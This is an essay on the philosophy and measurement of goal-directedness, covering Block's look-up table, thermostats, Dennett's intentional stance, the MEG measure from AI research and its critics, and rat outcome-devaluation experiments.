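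In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds conversations and has no hidden controller. Its programmers work out a sensible reply for every course that a conversation of limited length could take, and store the replies in a table. The machine converses as well as a person does, but only by looking up the conversation so far and printing the reply next to it. Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster. Nobody could build the machine, because the table would be too large. Even with only 10 possible inputs at each of 20 steps, the last step alone would need 10²⁰ entries. But Block's argument requires only that such a machine is possible in principle.

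Block's example was about intelligence, but it raises the same doubt about goals. The machine seems to want to keep the conversation going, although its programmers made every choice in advance. If this is a reason to deny that the machine has goals, it may also count against the thermostat, whose rule is a table with three rows (too cold, turn the heat on; too hot, turn it off; otherwise, change nothing). A defender could reply that the thermostat measures the temperature and compares it with a setting, so it responds correctly even to temperatures its designer never considered. Block's machine, by contrast, has no answer to a remark its programmers left out.

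A definition of goals therefore has to exclude two kinds of case. The stone and the twitching creature fit the utility model only because the model is so permissive, while the marionette and the look-up table behave as a system with goals would. Restricting the utility functions might exclude the first kind, but it cannot exclude the second without also excluding people, whose behaviour fits the same functions.

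### Restricting the utility function

The most direct response to the proof is to let utilities depend only on what happens in the world, and not on the system's own acts. This excludes the function u and the twitching creature's supposed goal of twitching, but not the thermostat's goal, which concerns the temperature of the room. However, it also excludes the goal of a dancer who wants to perform certain steps. The restriction is also easy to get around, because almost every act has some effect on its surroundings. An observer can give utility 1 to the air moving as it does when the creature twitches, so that the utility depends on the air and not on the act. Nor does the restriction exclude the stone, since its remaining on the hillside is an outcome of a sort.

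We could therefore also require the system to influence the outcome, so that the outcome would have been different if the system had acted differently. The stone fails this test because it cannot act differently. The thermostat passes as long as it is connected to the furnace. McCarthy considered a thermostat whose wires to the furnace had been cut. He still wanted to say that it knew whether the room was too cold, because describing it this way would help whoever had to repair it. It would be odd to say that cutting the wires removed its goal but left its beliefs. People can also have goals they have no influence over, as when someone dances to bring rain. The requirement is more plausible if it concerns the influence a system has when everything is working, or the influence it believes it has.

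Kenton and colleagues proposed a stricter causal test in 2023, under which an agent would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone connects the thermostat's wires to an air conditioner instead of the furnace. As the room gets colder, the thermostat keeps the air conditioner running, which makes the room even colder. A person with the same two switches would soon notice and change their behaviour. The simple thermostat fails this test, though one that could learn what its switches did would pass.

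A third proposal, which Pettit adopts, requires success across varied circumstances. This excludes a thermostat stuck on "heat", which may keep the room at 20 degrees one night but will overheat it on a warmer one. A working thermostat keeps the room at the set temperature through cold nights, open windows and a crowd of guests, up to the limits of the furnace. But the marble in the bowl also returns to the bottom from many starting points. Whether the thermostat passes depends on how many kinds of variation a system must handle. If one is enough, the thermostat and the sunflower both pass, but if the requirement is as demanding as the one Pettit's robot meets, both fail. The marionette and the look-up table pass easily.

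The last proposal is to count only simple utility functions. For a system with complicated behaviour, u is as long as a complete list of what the system does, whereas "keep the king safe" is short and still accounts for many chess moves. A reply to Shah, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, takes this approach. It accepts that maximising some utility function is not enough for having a goal, but holds that a system has a goal if maximising a utility function best explains what it does.

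A thermostat's goal is simple, but its rule is just as simple, so describing a single thermostat by its goal saves no words. McCarthy argued that it does save words when we describe thermostats as a class. One may contain a metal strip that bends as it warms, and another an electronic sensor, but the same three beliefs and one goal describe both. If simplicity is measured across the class, the thermostat still counts as having a goal.

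But simplicity alone cannot identify a system's goals, because the simplest utility function gives everything the utility 0 and fits every system. The researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised a further difficulty in 2018, which is that behaviour depends on both a system's goals and how well it pursues them. A thermostat that wants the room at 20 degrees and always chooses the best act behaves exactly like one that hates 20 degrees and always chooses the worst. The two descriptions are about equally short. We reject the second because we assume that systems are at least roughly competent, but neither the behaviour nor the simplicity of the descriptions supports that assumption.

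Even combined, these restrictions exclude a working thermostat only in their stricter versions, such as the air conditioner test. The weaker versions together still exclude the stone, the twitching creature and the stuck thermostat, so a system no longer has a goal just because its behaviour trivially fits one.

### Is agency relative to a frame of reference?

Abel and colleagues argue that there is no neutral way to choose among such restrictions. They start from four conditions for agency that Xabier Barandiaran and others published in 2009. An agent must have a boundary between itself and its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to what it senses. Abel and colleagues claim that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on a further commitment, which is chosen arbitrarily. They call a set of four such commitments a reference frame,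 and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a frame.

For the boundary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. We might count the stick as part of the agent or as part of its surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. For action, they note that a bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its own fall. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that their proposed causal test gives different answers depending on which variables the observer includes in the model.

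Abel and colleagues think goals are the most important case. The behaviour of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing so, and a rock's behaviour fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, we need some principle, such as a preference for simple functions, and we cannot work out which principle to use from the behaviour alone. Adaptation raises a similar problem. A thermostat adapts in the sense that its output changes with the temperature, but not in the sense of changing how it responds to a given temperature.

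This is a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and Abel and colleagues leave a precise definition of a reference frame to later work. They do show that anyone who says a thermostat is or is not an agent relies on some standard. Pettit's "intuitively" is one such standard, and another philosopher's intuitions might group the sunflower with the robot.

A fact can be relative without being arbitrary. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Once we have chosen a frame, her speed is a matter of fact, and if we want to know when she will reach the next station, we need her speed relative to the track. Similarly, a thermostat may be an agent by one standard and not by another, and both verdicts can be true. Which standard to use depends on what we want to use the concept of an agent for. If we want to predict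 how systems will respond to new situations, a standard by which a rock has a goal is a bad one, because attributing a goal to a rock doesn't help us predict what it will do.

Abel and colleagues seem close to accepting this. They say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be one. If it is, some frames are better than others, so the choice between them is not arbitrary.

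The stick example is also weaker than the others. The person and the person together with the stick are two different systems, so the question of whether each is an agent can have different answers without either answer being relative. Similarly, the marionette may have no goals although the larger system that includes its controller does. Abel and colleagues recognise that the boundary may differ in kind from the other conditions, and say that their argument does not depend on it.

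Their argument is most persuasive about borderline systems. By any standard worth using, a person has goals and a stone does not. But an engineer repairing a heating system and a philosopher studying the mind may have good reasons to apply different standards to a thermostat, and there may be no further fact about which of them is right.

### Two ways to live with the thermostat

One option is to accept that the thermostat is an agent, but a minimal one. Geometers count a circle as an ellipse because this makes the theory simpler, even though a circle lacks the elongation that makes most ellipses interesting. Dennett takes a similar view of the thermostat. He points out that the same mechanism, connected to different devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little about it makes its inner states about heat in particular. If engineers gave it more ways to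 sense and act, fewer interpretations would fit, but he thinks there is no single moment at which it would begin to have real beliefs.

This option requires no exact threshold, and it fits the fact that flexibility comes in degrees. But it makes it very easy for a system to count as having a goal. A virus that enters only cells with the right receptor might then qualify as easily as a thermostat. A biologist who doubted that viruses want anything would be unlikely to change her mind on hearing that they want to spread in the sense that a thermostat wants a room to be warm.

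The other option is to treat the thermostat as evidence that a system can behave in a way that fits a goal without having that goal. Searle takes this approach, although one can take it without sharing his certainty that thermostats have no beliefs. A defender might require that describing the system as having a goal improves our predictions, that the system represents its goal, or that the goal is the system's own and not its maker's. These requirements would also make it more informative to say that a virus or firm has goals, because a system could fail to meet them.

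Philosophers risk choosing a requirement just because it excludes the thermostat, and Okasha's doubts about treating intuitions as data apply here too. A strict requirement may also exclude more than its defenders intended. For example, the rule that guides a Portia spider to its prey is not much more complicated than a thermostat's, yet most people who deny that a thermostat has goals would still say that the spider is trying to catch something.

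## Can predictive success decide the question?

Under Dennett's test for goals, we assume that a system has beliefs and desires, predict its behaviour on that assumption, and check the results. If we predict better with the assumption than without it, the system has goals. The same test applies to a thermostat, a virus, a firm, a state and a person.

### The intentional stance

Dennett first described the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and later contrasted it with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from its composition and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the design stance, we ignore the physics and assume that the thing will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs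 on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that prediction fails and we have to return to the physics.

The intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent, and Dennett gives a procedure for using it. We first work out what the system ought to believe, crediting it with every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Next we work out what it ought to want. For people, we start with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then add whatever they believe is a means to these. We then predict that the system will act to further its desires given its beliefs. We assume perfect rationality at first and lower that standard as the system makes mistakes.

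The procedure seldom predicts a single action. A chess player usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. If we assume that the player wants to win, we can rule out most of the legal moves, but we still can't predict which of the remaining ones the player will choose.

Dennett claims that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that this makes goals depend on the observer's limitations. Martians who knew enough physics could predict every movement on Wall Street from the particles alone, so from their point of view people would have no beliefs or desires. Dennett replies that a stockbroker who wants 500 shares of General Motors could order them with any of countless finger movements and tones of voice, and the market would respond in the same way. Martians who calculated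 only the movements he actually made would not know this. Dennett therefore holds that whether the stance works is an objective fact, even though we choose whether to adopt it.

### When is a pattern real?

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. His example is six frames of 900 dots, each printed by a rule that repeats ten black dots and then ten white ones, which produces five black bars. He added random errors to the printing, few in some frames and many in others. Giving the colour of every dot in a frame takes 900 bits. If the frame has few errors, it is shorter to state the rule and list the exceptions. In the worst frame, the exceptions take up so much room that stating the rule saves nothing, and nobody can see the bars either.

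If each dot has a 1 per cent chance of being the wrong colour, an efficient code needs only about 73 bits on average to record the errors. It needs about 730 bits at 25 per cent and all 900 at 50 per cent. Short descriptions and good predictions go together because an efficient code gives the shortest labels to the most likely outcomes. McAllister, a philosopher of science, notes that Dennett also requires projectability, meaning that the pattern must carry over to new data. A run of twenty heads is easy to describe but doesn't help predict the next toss of a fair coin.

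Such patterns are useful even to someone who knows all the physics. In John Conway's Game of Life, every square on a grid is on or off. At each step, a square will be on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stay as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise be off. Some arrangements of squares work as a computer, so a vast one could in principle play chess. An observer could predict its next move by applying this rule to trillions of squares over hundreds of thousands of steps. Working out the best chess move and predicting that would be far quicker, though the prediction could be wrong if the program plays badly. Dennett thinks we save about as much work when we predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at them.

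The criterion of predictive success allows more than one pattern in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on a simple pattern and budgets for many errors, and Brown, who has found a more complicated pattern and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his pattern is easier to use and lets him place more bets. Dennett thinks there may be no ground for saying that one is right and the other wrong. If he is correct, two different accounts of a firm's goals could both be true.

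### Better than what?

By this criterion, a system has goals to the extent that assuming them improves prediction over the alternatives, so much depends on what the alternatives are. Dennett ruled out the lectern because we already knew what it would do, but he does not want to say that a system lacks goals whenever a clever enough observer could predict its behavior without assuming them.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a comparison that does not depend on the observer. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of this behaviour and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food therefore unites facts that physiology would explain separately. Bennett calls this the unity condition. A single thermostat seems to fail it, because one bending metal strip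 explains everything the thermostat does. McCarthy's whole class of thermostats might meet it, since their mechanisms have little in common except what they keep constant.

### Three tests from AI research

Researchers in artificial intelligence have made the criterion precise, partly to detect goals that nobody meant to give a system. Orseau and colleagues (2018) calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than "just a device". According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the method gives simpler utility functions a higher starting probability, which counts against functions that merely copy a system's behaviour. It then assumes that an agent usually takes the best available action and otherwise acts at random, and it updates the probabilities as the system acts.

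As a simplified example of the updating, suppose a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 8 times out of 10. The agent hypothesis gives each such move a probability of 0.8, while the device hypothesis, that the mouse moves at random, gives it 0.5. The record is then (0.8⁸ × 0.2²) ÷ 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.9 times as likely under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis. If we started out thinking the two equally probable, the probability that the mouse is an agent rises to 6.9 ÷ 7.9, or about 0.87. But if the device hypothesis is instead that the mouse is a device that turns towards the smell of cheese with probability 0.8, both hypotheses predict the record equally well, and only the starting probabilities can make one more probable than the other.

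Kenton and colleagues test whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. Their test needs a causal model with two kinds of variable. Some stand for events, such as which way a mouse moves, and others for the mechanisms behind events, such as how moving left affects the mouse's chance of getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues object that the theory doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism, so the same mouse counts as an agent if the model includes mechanism variables and not if it leaves them out. They also object that the verdict is yes or no, while Dennett's criterion allows for degrees. MacDermott and one of his co-authors, Tom Everitt, also helped to devise the earlier test.

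Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is a proposed measure of how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random.

### Scoring a mouse and a thermostat

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate MEG with a mouse and a piece of cheese that is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards it with probability 0.8. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the mouse's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

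The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese doesn't specify how good it is at getting cheese, so we need a model for every level of success. For each expected utility the mouse could achieve, the method selects the most random behaviour that would achieve it. ("Maximum entropy" refers to this step, since entropy measures randomness.) This way, we assume nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does. In this case, the most random behaviour at each level of success is to move towards the cheese with the same probability, q, whichever side it is on. A model mouse that did better on the left than on the right would be more predictable than its overall success requires. The expected utility is 2q − 1, and q can be anything from 0 to 1.

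We now look for the value of q that best predicts the real mouse. The score for each prediction is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. This is 0 if the model was certain of it and increasingly negative the less the model expected it. The real mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so a model's average score is:

0.8 × ln q + 0.2 × ln(1 − q)

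The slope of this function is 0.8/q − 0.2/(1 − q), which is zero when q = 0.8. At that value the average score is 0.8 × (−0.223) + 0.2 × (−1.609) = −0.50. Random choice gives each move a probability of 0.5 and so scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. MEG is the difference:

MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

For a perfect mouse, the best model has q = 1 and scores ln 1 = 0, so MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. The same calculation gives the MEG of any other mouse.

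| Chance of moving towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.69 |

These scores also measure compression. Dividing by ln 2 converts them into bits, so 0.19 becomes 0.28 bits per move. If we already know where the cheese was each time, recording a thousand moves in full takes 1,000 bits, but a code based on the mouse's goal takes about 722. By Dennett's criterion, the goal is a real pattern in the mouse's behaviour.

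Suppose a thermostat can turn the heat on or off in a room that is cold half the time and warm half the time. The utility is 1 if the room becomes comfortable and −1 if it doesn't. Turning the heat on makes a cold room comfortable, turning it off makes a warm room comfortable, and the thermostat always takes the correct action. The calculation is the same as for the perfect mouse, with "cold" and "warm" in place of "left" and "right", so the thermostat scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

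So MEG grades simple systems rather than excluding them, and it can give higher scores to systems with more options. A single decision can contribute at most ln n, where n is the number of options. A lectern has only one option, so it can never score above ln 1 = 0. If a chess player has 30 legal moves and the desire to win narrows them to 6 equally likely ones, the gain is ln 30 − ln 6 = 1.61, more than twice the thermostat's 0.69 per decision. But scores also add up over time. A thermostat that makes 24 faultless decisions in a day can reach 24 × 0.69 = 16.6, so comparing totals makes sense only for problems of similar size.

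The thermostat does well partly because MEG compares the goal only with random choice. The rule "heat on when cold, off when warm" also predicts the thermostat perfectly, without mentioning a goal. Orseau and colleagues' method at least allows a comparison with such a rule. MEG can show that the thermostat behaves as if it wanted a comfortable room, but not that this is the best way to describe it.

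### What affects the score

MacDermott and colleagues prove three results about MEG. One is that adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, leaves the score unchanged. The score should not change, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms leave the scale and zero point of utilities open. A cruder method, which puts the utilities straight into a standard formula for behaviour, lacks this property. It predicts the perfect mouse better if cheese is worth 2 and no cheese −2 than if they are worth 1 and −1, although both utility functions represent the same preferences.

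The number can also be negative, and multiplying by −1 turns wanting cheese into wanting to avoid it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69 for wanting cheese, as the top row of the table shows. MacDermott and colleagues defend this score by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and never getting the cheese is as unlikely as always getting it. They add that anyone who dislikes this result can give negative scores to systems that do worse than chance.

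The difference matters for a thermostat with swapped wires, whose signal for heat turns the furnace off. It makes the room uncomfortable every time, yet it scores 0.69 for comfort on the unsigned measure and −0.69 with the minus sign. But adding the minus sign only assumes that the system is competent, which, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, we cannot derive from its behaviour.

Another of the three results is that MEG is never below zero and, for a system that makes several decisions, never above the sum of ln n over those decisions. Random choice always scores zero, and a system reaches the maximum if it follows a uniquely best or uniquely worst policy.

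The third result is that a system scores zero for a utility function it cannot influence. If nothing the system does affects the outcome, all behaviours have the same expected utility. The most random behaviour with that utility is then random choice, so assuming the goal adds nothing to our predictions.

If a system's goal is unknown, the observer can choose an outcome and take the highest score for any utility function defined on it. For the mouse, there are effectively only three functions to try: one that ranks cheese higher, one that ranks no cheese higher, and one that ranks them equally. The choice of outcome is crucial because, if it includes the system's own actions, every system that never acts at random can get the maximum score, and the problem of trivial fit returns. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out.

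They also show that MEG favours nearby ends over distant ones. If kidneys affected survival only through the water content of the blood, their score for water content would be at least as high as their score for survival. Okasha objected to Nagel that the kidneys' behaviour fits both ends. MEG does not help to decide which is the goal, because it would score water content at least as high even if the kidneys regulated water only for the sake of survival.

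### A goal that scores higher than the real one

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated agent in a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in one corner. It gains 10 points for being in the goal square in another corner, loses 10 for being on a cliff between the two, and loses 1 for being anywhere else. Wind sometimes pushes it a square closer to the cliff than the move it chose. In one experiment, the researchers increased the share of moves the agent made at random from 10 to 50 per cent, and its score on the measure for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2. They also trained a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, and the score for that function fell from 26.1 to 2.9.

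In the other experiment the agent always played as well as possible, but they made its task easier by extending the goal over more squares.

| Length of the goal region | Score for the true reward | Highest score the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward fell overall, though not at the last step, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to succeed. The other score stayed high. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like an agent that wanted only those. (In the first row, the search found less than the true reward's score because it can miss the best function, so its results are only lower bounds.)

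The measure thus behaves roughly as its designers intended, at least in a small simulation. But the experiments also show that the utility function with the highest score need not be the one that produced the behaviour. The researchers knew the true reward because they had written it. An observer studying a virus would have no such reward to check against, and might also settle on a utility function that is too narrow.

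Applying MEG outside a simulation is even harder. The analyst has to try out different ways of behaving in the system's environment, not just watch what the system does. This is possible with a thermostat, but hardly with a state that has already rejected a treaty. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if a single early choice takes them into different surroundings.

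### Cheese that isn't there

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections use the example of a mouse looking for cheese. They first remove the cheese, which makes every way of moving equally good at obtaining it, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that searches. They conclude that the measure counts any agent as directed towards anything beyond its influence.

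The result about influence rebuts this charge, because MEG gives a mouse with no cheese a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any mouse could get in this case, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. The behaviours do score equally, but only because MEG detects no direction towards the cheese in any of them. The same result also applies to a stone that craves cheese, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that it may.

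Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the only outcome in the model is whether the mouse ends up in the hole, all its options have the same utility and the mouse scores zero. If the model also includes how quickly the mouse gets there, the score may be higher. They are right that the result depends on how we set up the model, but the two setups test for different goals, reaching the hole and reaching it fast.

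A better objection, raised by the missing cheese, is that the measure is too strict. A mouse that searches every corner for cheese seems to want it even if there is none, just as a salmon seems to want to reach a stream that has dried up. Both animals score zero on MEG for reaching what they are looking for. MacDermott and colleagues would say that the score measures evidence, so a zero is not evidence that the goal is missing. This is a reasonable defence of MEG as a measurement, but it means that having a goal is not the same thing as scoring well on MEG.

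One remedy is to test the system where success is possible. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a newer method, which Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025 for language models. Researchers first estimate the system's capabilities in controlled conditions, then work out the best it could do with them and compare that with what it actually does. This distinguishes a system that lacks the ability to do something from one that has the ability but doesn't use it. A biologist could test salmon in a stream that still runs, but there is no similar way to find out what a state would do if its preferred treaty were available.

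### Which cheese?

A different objection concerns how finely we should specify a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, whether it wants to eat the cheese or just to have it, and whether cream cheese would do. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Adding a condition to a goal always produces another goal, and often both fit the same behaviour.

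The result about influence doesn't help here, because the mouse can influence all of these outcomes. More observations help with some of them. If we offer the mouse cream cheese and it walks past, we have evidence that it isn't seeking cream cheese. But we cannot test every condition, and the grid experiment shows that a narrower goal can score higher than the true one even when we have all the data.

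Dennett answers instead that many desires are not so specific. He imagines a customer who orders baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. The customer wanted beans, but no particular number. Dennett thinks that language makes people state their desires more precisely than they feel them, and that this misleads us into thinking of desires as sentences in the head. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether a mouse wants cheese or only soft cheese, though the mouse may still want something to eat.

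This reply is weaker when a difference in goals would lead to different behaviour later. An airline that wants profit and an airline that wants market share may set the same fares for years, then set different ones in a recession. Until then, we can't tell them apart by their behaviour, even though the difference between their goals is more than a matter of words.

### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard then put two mice in the grid. Each can smell the cheese and watch the other, and they move at the same time. If each mouse's choice depends on the other's, the arrows in the causal model form a loop, and the usual method of calculating probabilities no longer works. If the mice are competing, each also has to reason about the other's reasoning. When one moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or be bluffing. Game theory offers ways to break the loop, but the amount of calculation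 grows exponentially with the number of choices.

This difficulty does not always prevent measurement. Mice take time to react, so we can often avoid the loop by letting each mouse respond to the other's previous move. We can also treat the second mouse as part of the first one's surroundings and measure the first mouse as before, but the score then holds only while the second mouse keeps behaving the same way. An airline's fares might look like the pursuit of profit against one set of rivals and like something else against another. Firms and states spend much of their time responding to each other, so this objection affects them more than it affects a thermostat. The result about influence does not help here either, because each mouse does influence whether it gets the cheese.

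Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes the relation between a system and the model we use to observe it, not a property of the system. They don't reject such measures altogether, but ask researchers to state their assumptions and to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations. Much of this is compatible with Dennett. For a given mouse and outcome, with random choice as the alternative, the score of 0.19 is not a matter of opinion. Their objections do show that no single score can identify a system's goals, because someone has to choose the outcomes first.

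### One slime mould, four descriptions

In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) treats calling something an agent as a way of compressing its behaviour, which scientists in different fields do differently depending on what they want to predict. His main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that spreads through a maze, withdraws from the dead ends and settles on the shortest path between food sources. If researchers cut that path, it soon finds the next best one.

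A control theorist can model each tube of the slime mould as correcting towards a target density while exchanging material with its neighbours. This model requires feedback but no memory. A developmental biologist sees the regions of the cell as small agents whose local goals add up to a larger one. A computer scientist may describe the same process as an algorithm for finding short paths, without any agent. Hallgren expects cognitive scientists to deny that the slime mould is an agent, because it has no working memory and no representation of a goal.

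Hallgren also uses literature reviews to compare what six fields require of their models. All six treat goal-directedness as necessary. Four also require memory, but evolutionary theory and control theory require very little. He calls the comparison illustrative, and it describes typical attitudes in each field, not survey results.

Hallgren concludes that agency depends on which model suits a purpose and is not an inherent property to be discovered. But his own example gives prediction a larger role than this suggests. The control model implies that a slime mould will not improve from one trial to the next, while the biologist's model implies that it will adapt to new kinds of disturbance. Researchers can test both claims. If one model predicts better across the whole range of mazes, the choice between them no longer depends only on the researcher's field.

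Predictive success cannot decide between two models that predict equally well. It cannot distinguish Block's look-up table from the person whose conversation it imitates, because assuming that they have goals improves our predictions of both by the same amount. Dennett thinks that such cases matter little in practice. He argues that as a system becomes able to sense and do more, its inner organisation has to match its surroundings more closely, until we can say that it represents them.

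## Must the goal be represented inside the system?

A salmon heading for a dry stream and a cat waiting at an empty mousehole both seem to have goals that their behaviour does not reveal. Many biologists and philosophers therefore look for an inner state that specifies the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. Such a state could exist even if the salmon never reached its stream, and it could determine whether the cat is waiting for a mouse or a bird.

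An inner state would also explain how a goal can influence behaviour. The salmon's arrival cannot cause its journey, because the arrival comes later, but an inner state that specifies the arrival exists before the fish sets out and so can cause the journey.

### From programs to representations

Ernst Mayr thought that this inner state was an evolved program. As Okasha describes his view, a goal-directed process has an end point where it stops, and a program that encodes the end point and guides the process towards it. For example, a bacterium swims until it reaches an area with more oxygen. Mayr mainly meant instructions in DNA, but he allowed for learning by distinguishing "closed" programs, which genes fix completely, from "open" ones, which experience can modify. He thought that feedback could make a process more precise, but that the process had a goal because a program started it.

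Nagel thought this view included too much, since the knee jerk is programmed but doesn't seem to be aimed at anything. He also found the idea of an open program obscure. He argued that Mayr's way of excluding automatic processes would exclude the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to include. His main objection was that nobody can see the program, so we must judge whether something has a goal on other grounds. That objection is about how we recognise goals, and it leaves open whether having a goal requires a program.

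Okasha rejects the program view for a different reason. Genes help to cause all the processes that Mayr had in mind, but which genes are active often depends on conditions outside them. This makes it hard to see the genome as a fixed set of instructions that starts each process. Mayr also struggles to explain why deliberate human actions, such as writing an article, belong in the same class, since nothing in the writer's DNA specifies the article.

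Okasha prefers to call a system goal-directed only if it has an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour. The state need not be conscious, since cognitive scientists attribute representations even to parts of organisms. In the simplest case, the system compares its actual state with the represented one and acts to reduce the difference. Okasha thinks some animal behaviour works like this, but he is less sure about a tadpole's growth. The tadpole's genes would have to represent the adult frog, and the claim that genes represent anything is more controversial than the claim that brains do. He concludes that if the processes biologists call goal-directed do not all involve such a representation, they are not a natural kind.

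This account excludes the marble, since nothing in the bowl specifies the bottom as a target. But a thermostat with a dial fits it fairly well. The dial specifies a temperature, a metal strip registers the actual one, and the furnace reduces the difference. A criterion that excludes the thermostat must therefore require more than an inner state that plays the role of the dial setting.

### Does a goal require language?

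Donald Davidson set a much stricter requirement, arguing in 1982 that only creatures with a language can have beliefs and desires, so on his view a cat does not literally want a mouse. His argument was almost entirely philosophical, and Okasha reports that few scientists who study animal behaviour accept the conclusion. If inner representations cause much of what people do, they probably cause some of what other animals do too, because we share ancestors and have similar nervous systems.

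Davidson's requirement also has the odd consequence that a cat fails it while firms and states might meet it, since they produce a great deal of language, including plans, minutes and treaties. A defender could reply that the language belongs to the people in the firm or state.

The ethologist David McFarland doubted that mental representations exist. He concluded that not even people pursue goals, and that natural selection has given us the illusion that we do. Most readers will find this hard to believe, but it shows a risk of defining goals by inner states. Under such a definition, discoveries about the brain could show that nobody has goals.

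### Rats and spoiled sugar

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests that do not require language. His goal criterion requires an action to respond to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food should press less once it no longer wants the food. His instrumental criterion requires an action to respond to a change in the link between action and outcome. If pulling a chain starts to produce food and pressing the lever no longer does, the rat should be able to learn to pull the chain. An action that fails these tests is a habit.

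In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson reported the classic experiment on the goal criterion. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made them ill after they ate the pellets, so that they ate fewer. When the rats next had access to the lever, they pressed it less than rats that had not learned to connect the pellets with illness.

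The design depends on the lever producing no pellets during this last stage. If pellets had appeared, the rats could have learned on the spot that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without them, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. A habit of pressing at the sight of the lever would have continued unchanged.

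*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) showed that the result can be harder to interpret. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to earn water by performing two actions in order. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half did the reverse. After 15 training sessions, the rats had one 30-minute session with sugar solution as the reward. Eight rats received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, immediately afterwards. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar.

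The next day, the rats had 30 minutes with the lever and the chain but no reward. The two groups performed the opening action about equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the final action less than the others did, by well more than chance would easily explain. During the sugar session, the groups had performed the final action at similar rates, 6.9 and 6.5 times a minute.

The opening action looked like a habit, but a second experiment suggests that it may have been goal-directed. Balleine and colleagues injected all the rats at once and then let half of them taste the sugar again. These rats performed the opening action less than rats that had tasted only water, while the final action did not change. So the opening action may not have fallen earlier because the rats had not yet discovered that they disliked the sugar. Balleine and colleagues attribute the earlier fall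 in the final action, which had looked goal-directed, to Pavlovian conditioning, the kind of learning by which a bell comes to make a dog salivate. If they are right, the final action is weaker evidence of a goal than the opening action, although only the final action seemed to pass the test.

Other results fit this explanation. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on how much they pressed a lever for food pellets unless they had already eaten the pellets when they were not hungry. Robert Rescorla found that less hungry rats responded less even without this experience, but Balleine and colleagues point out that in his apparatus nothing came between the rat's action and the reward. In their own earlier studies, a rat had to push open a panel between pressing the lever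 and getting the food.

The experiments are fairly good evidence that rats store a value for an outcome and use it to decide what to do. The stored value can also be out of date, as it was for rats that had not tasted the sugar again. This supports calling it a representation, because a representation can be wrong.

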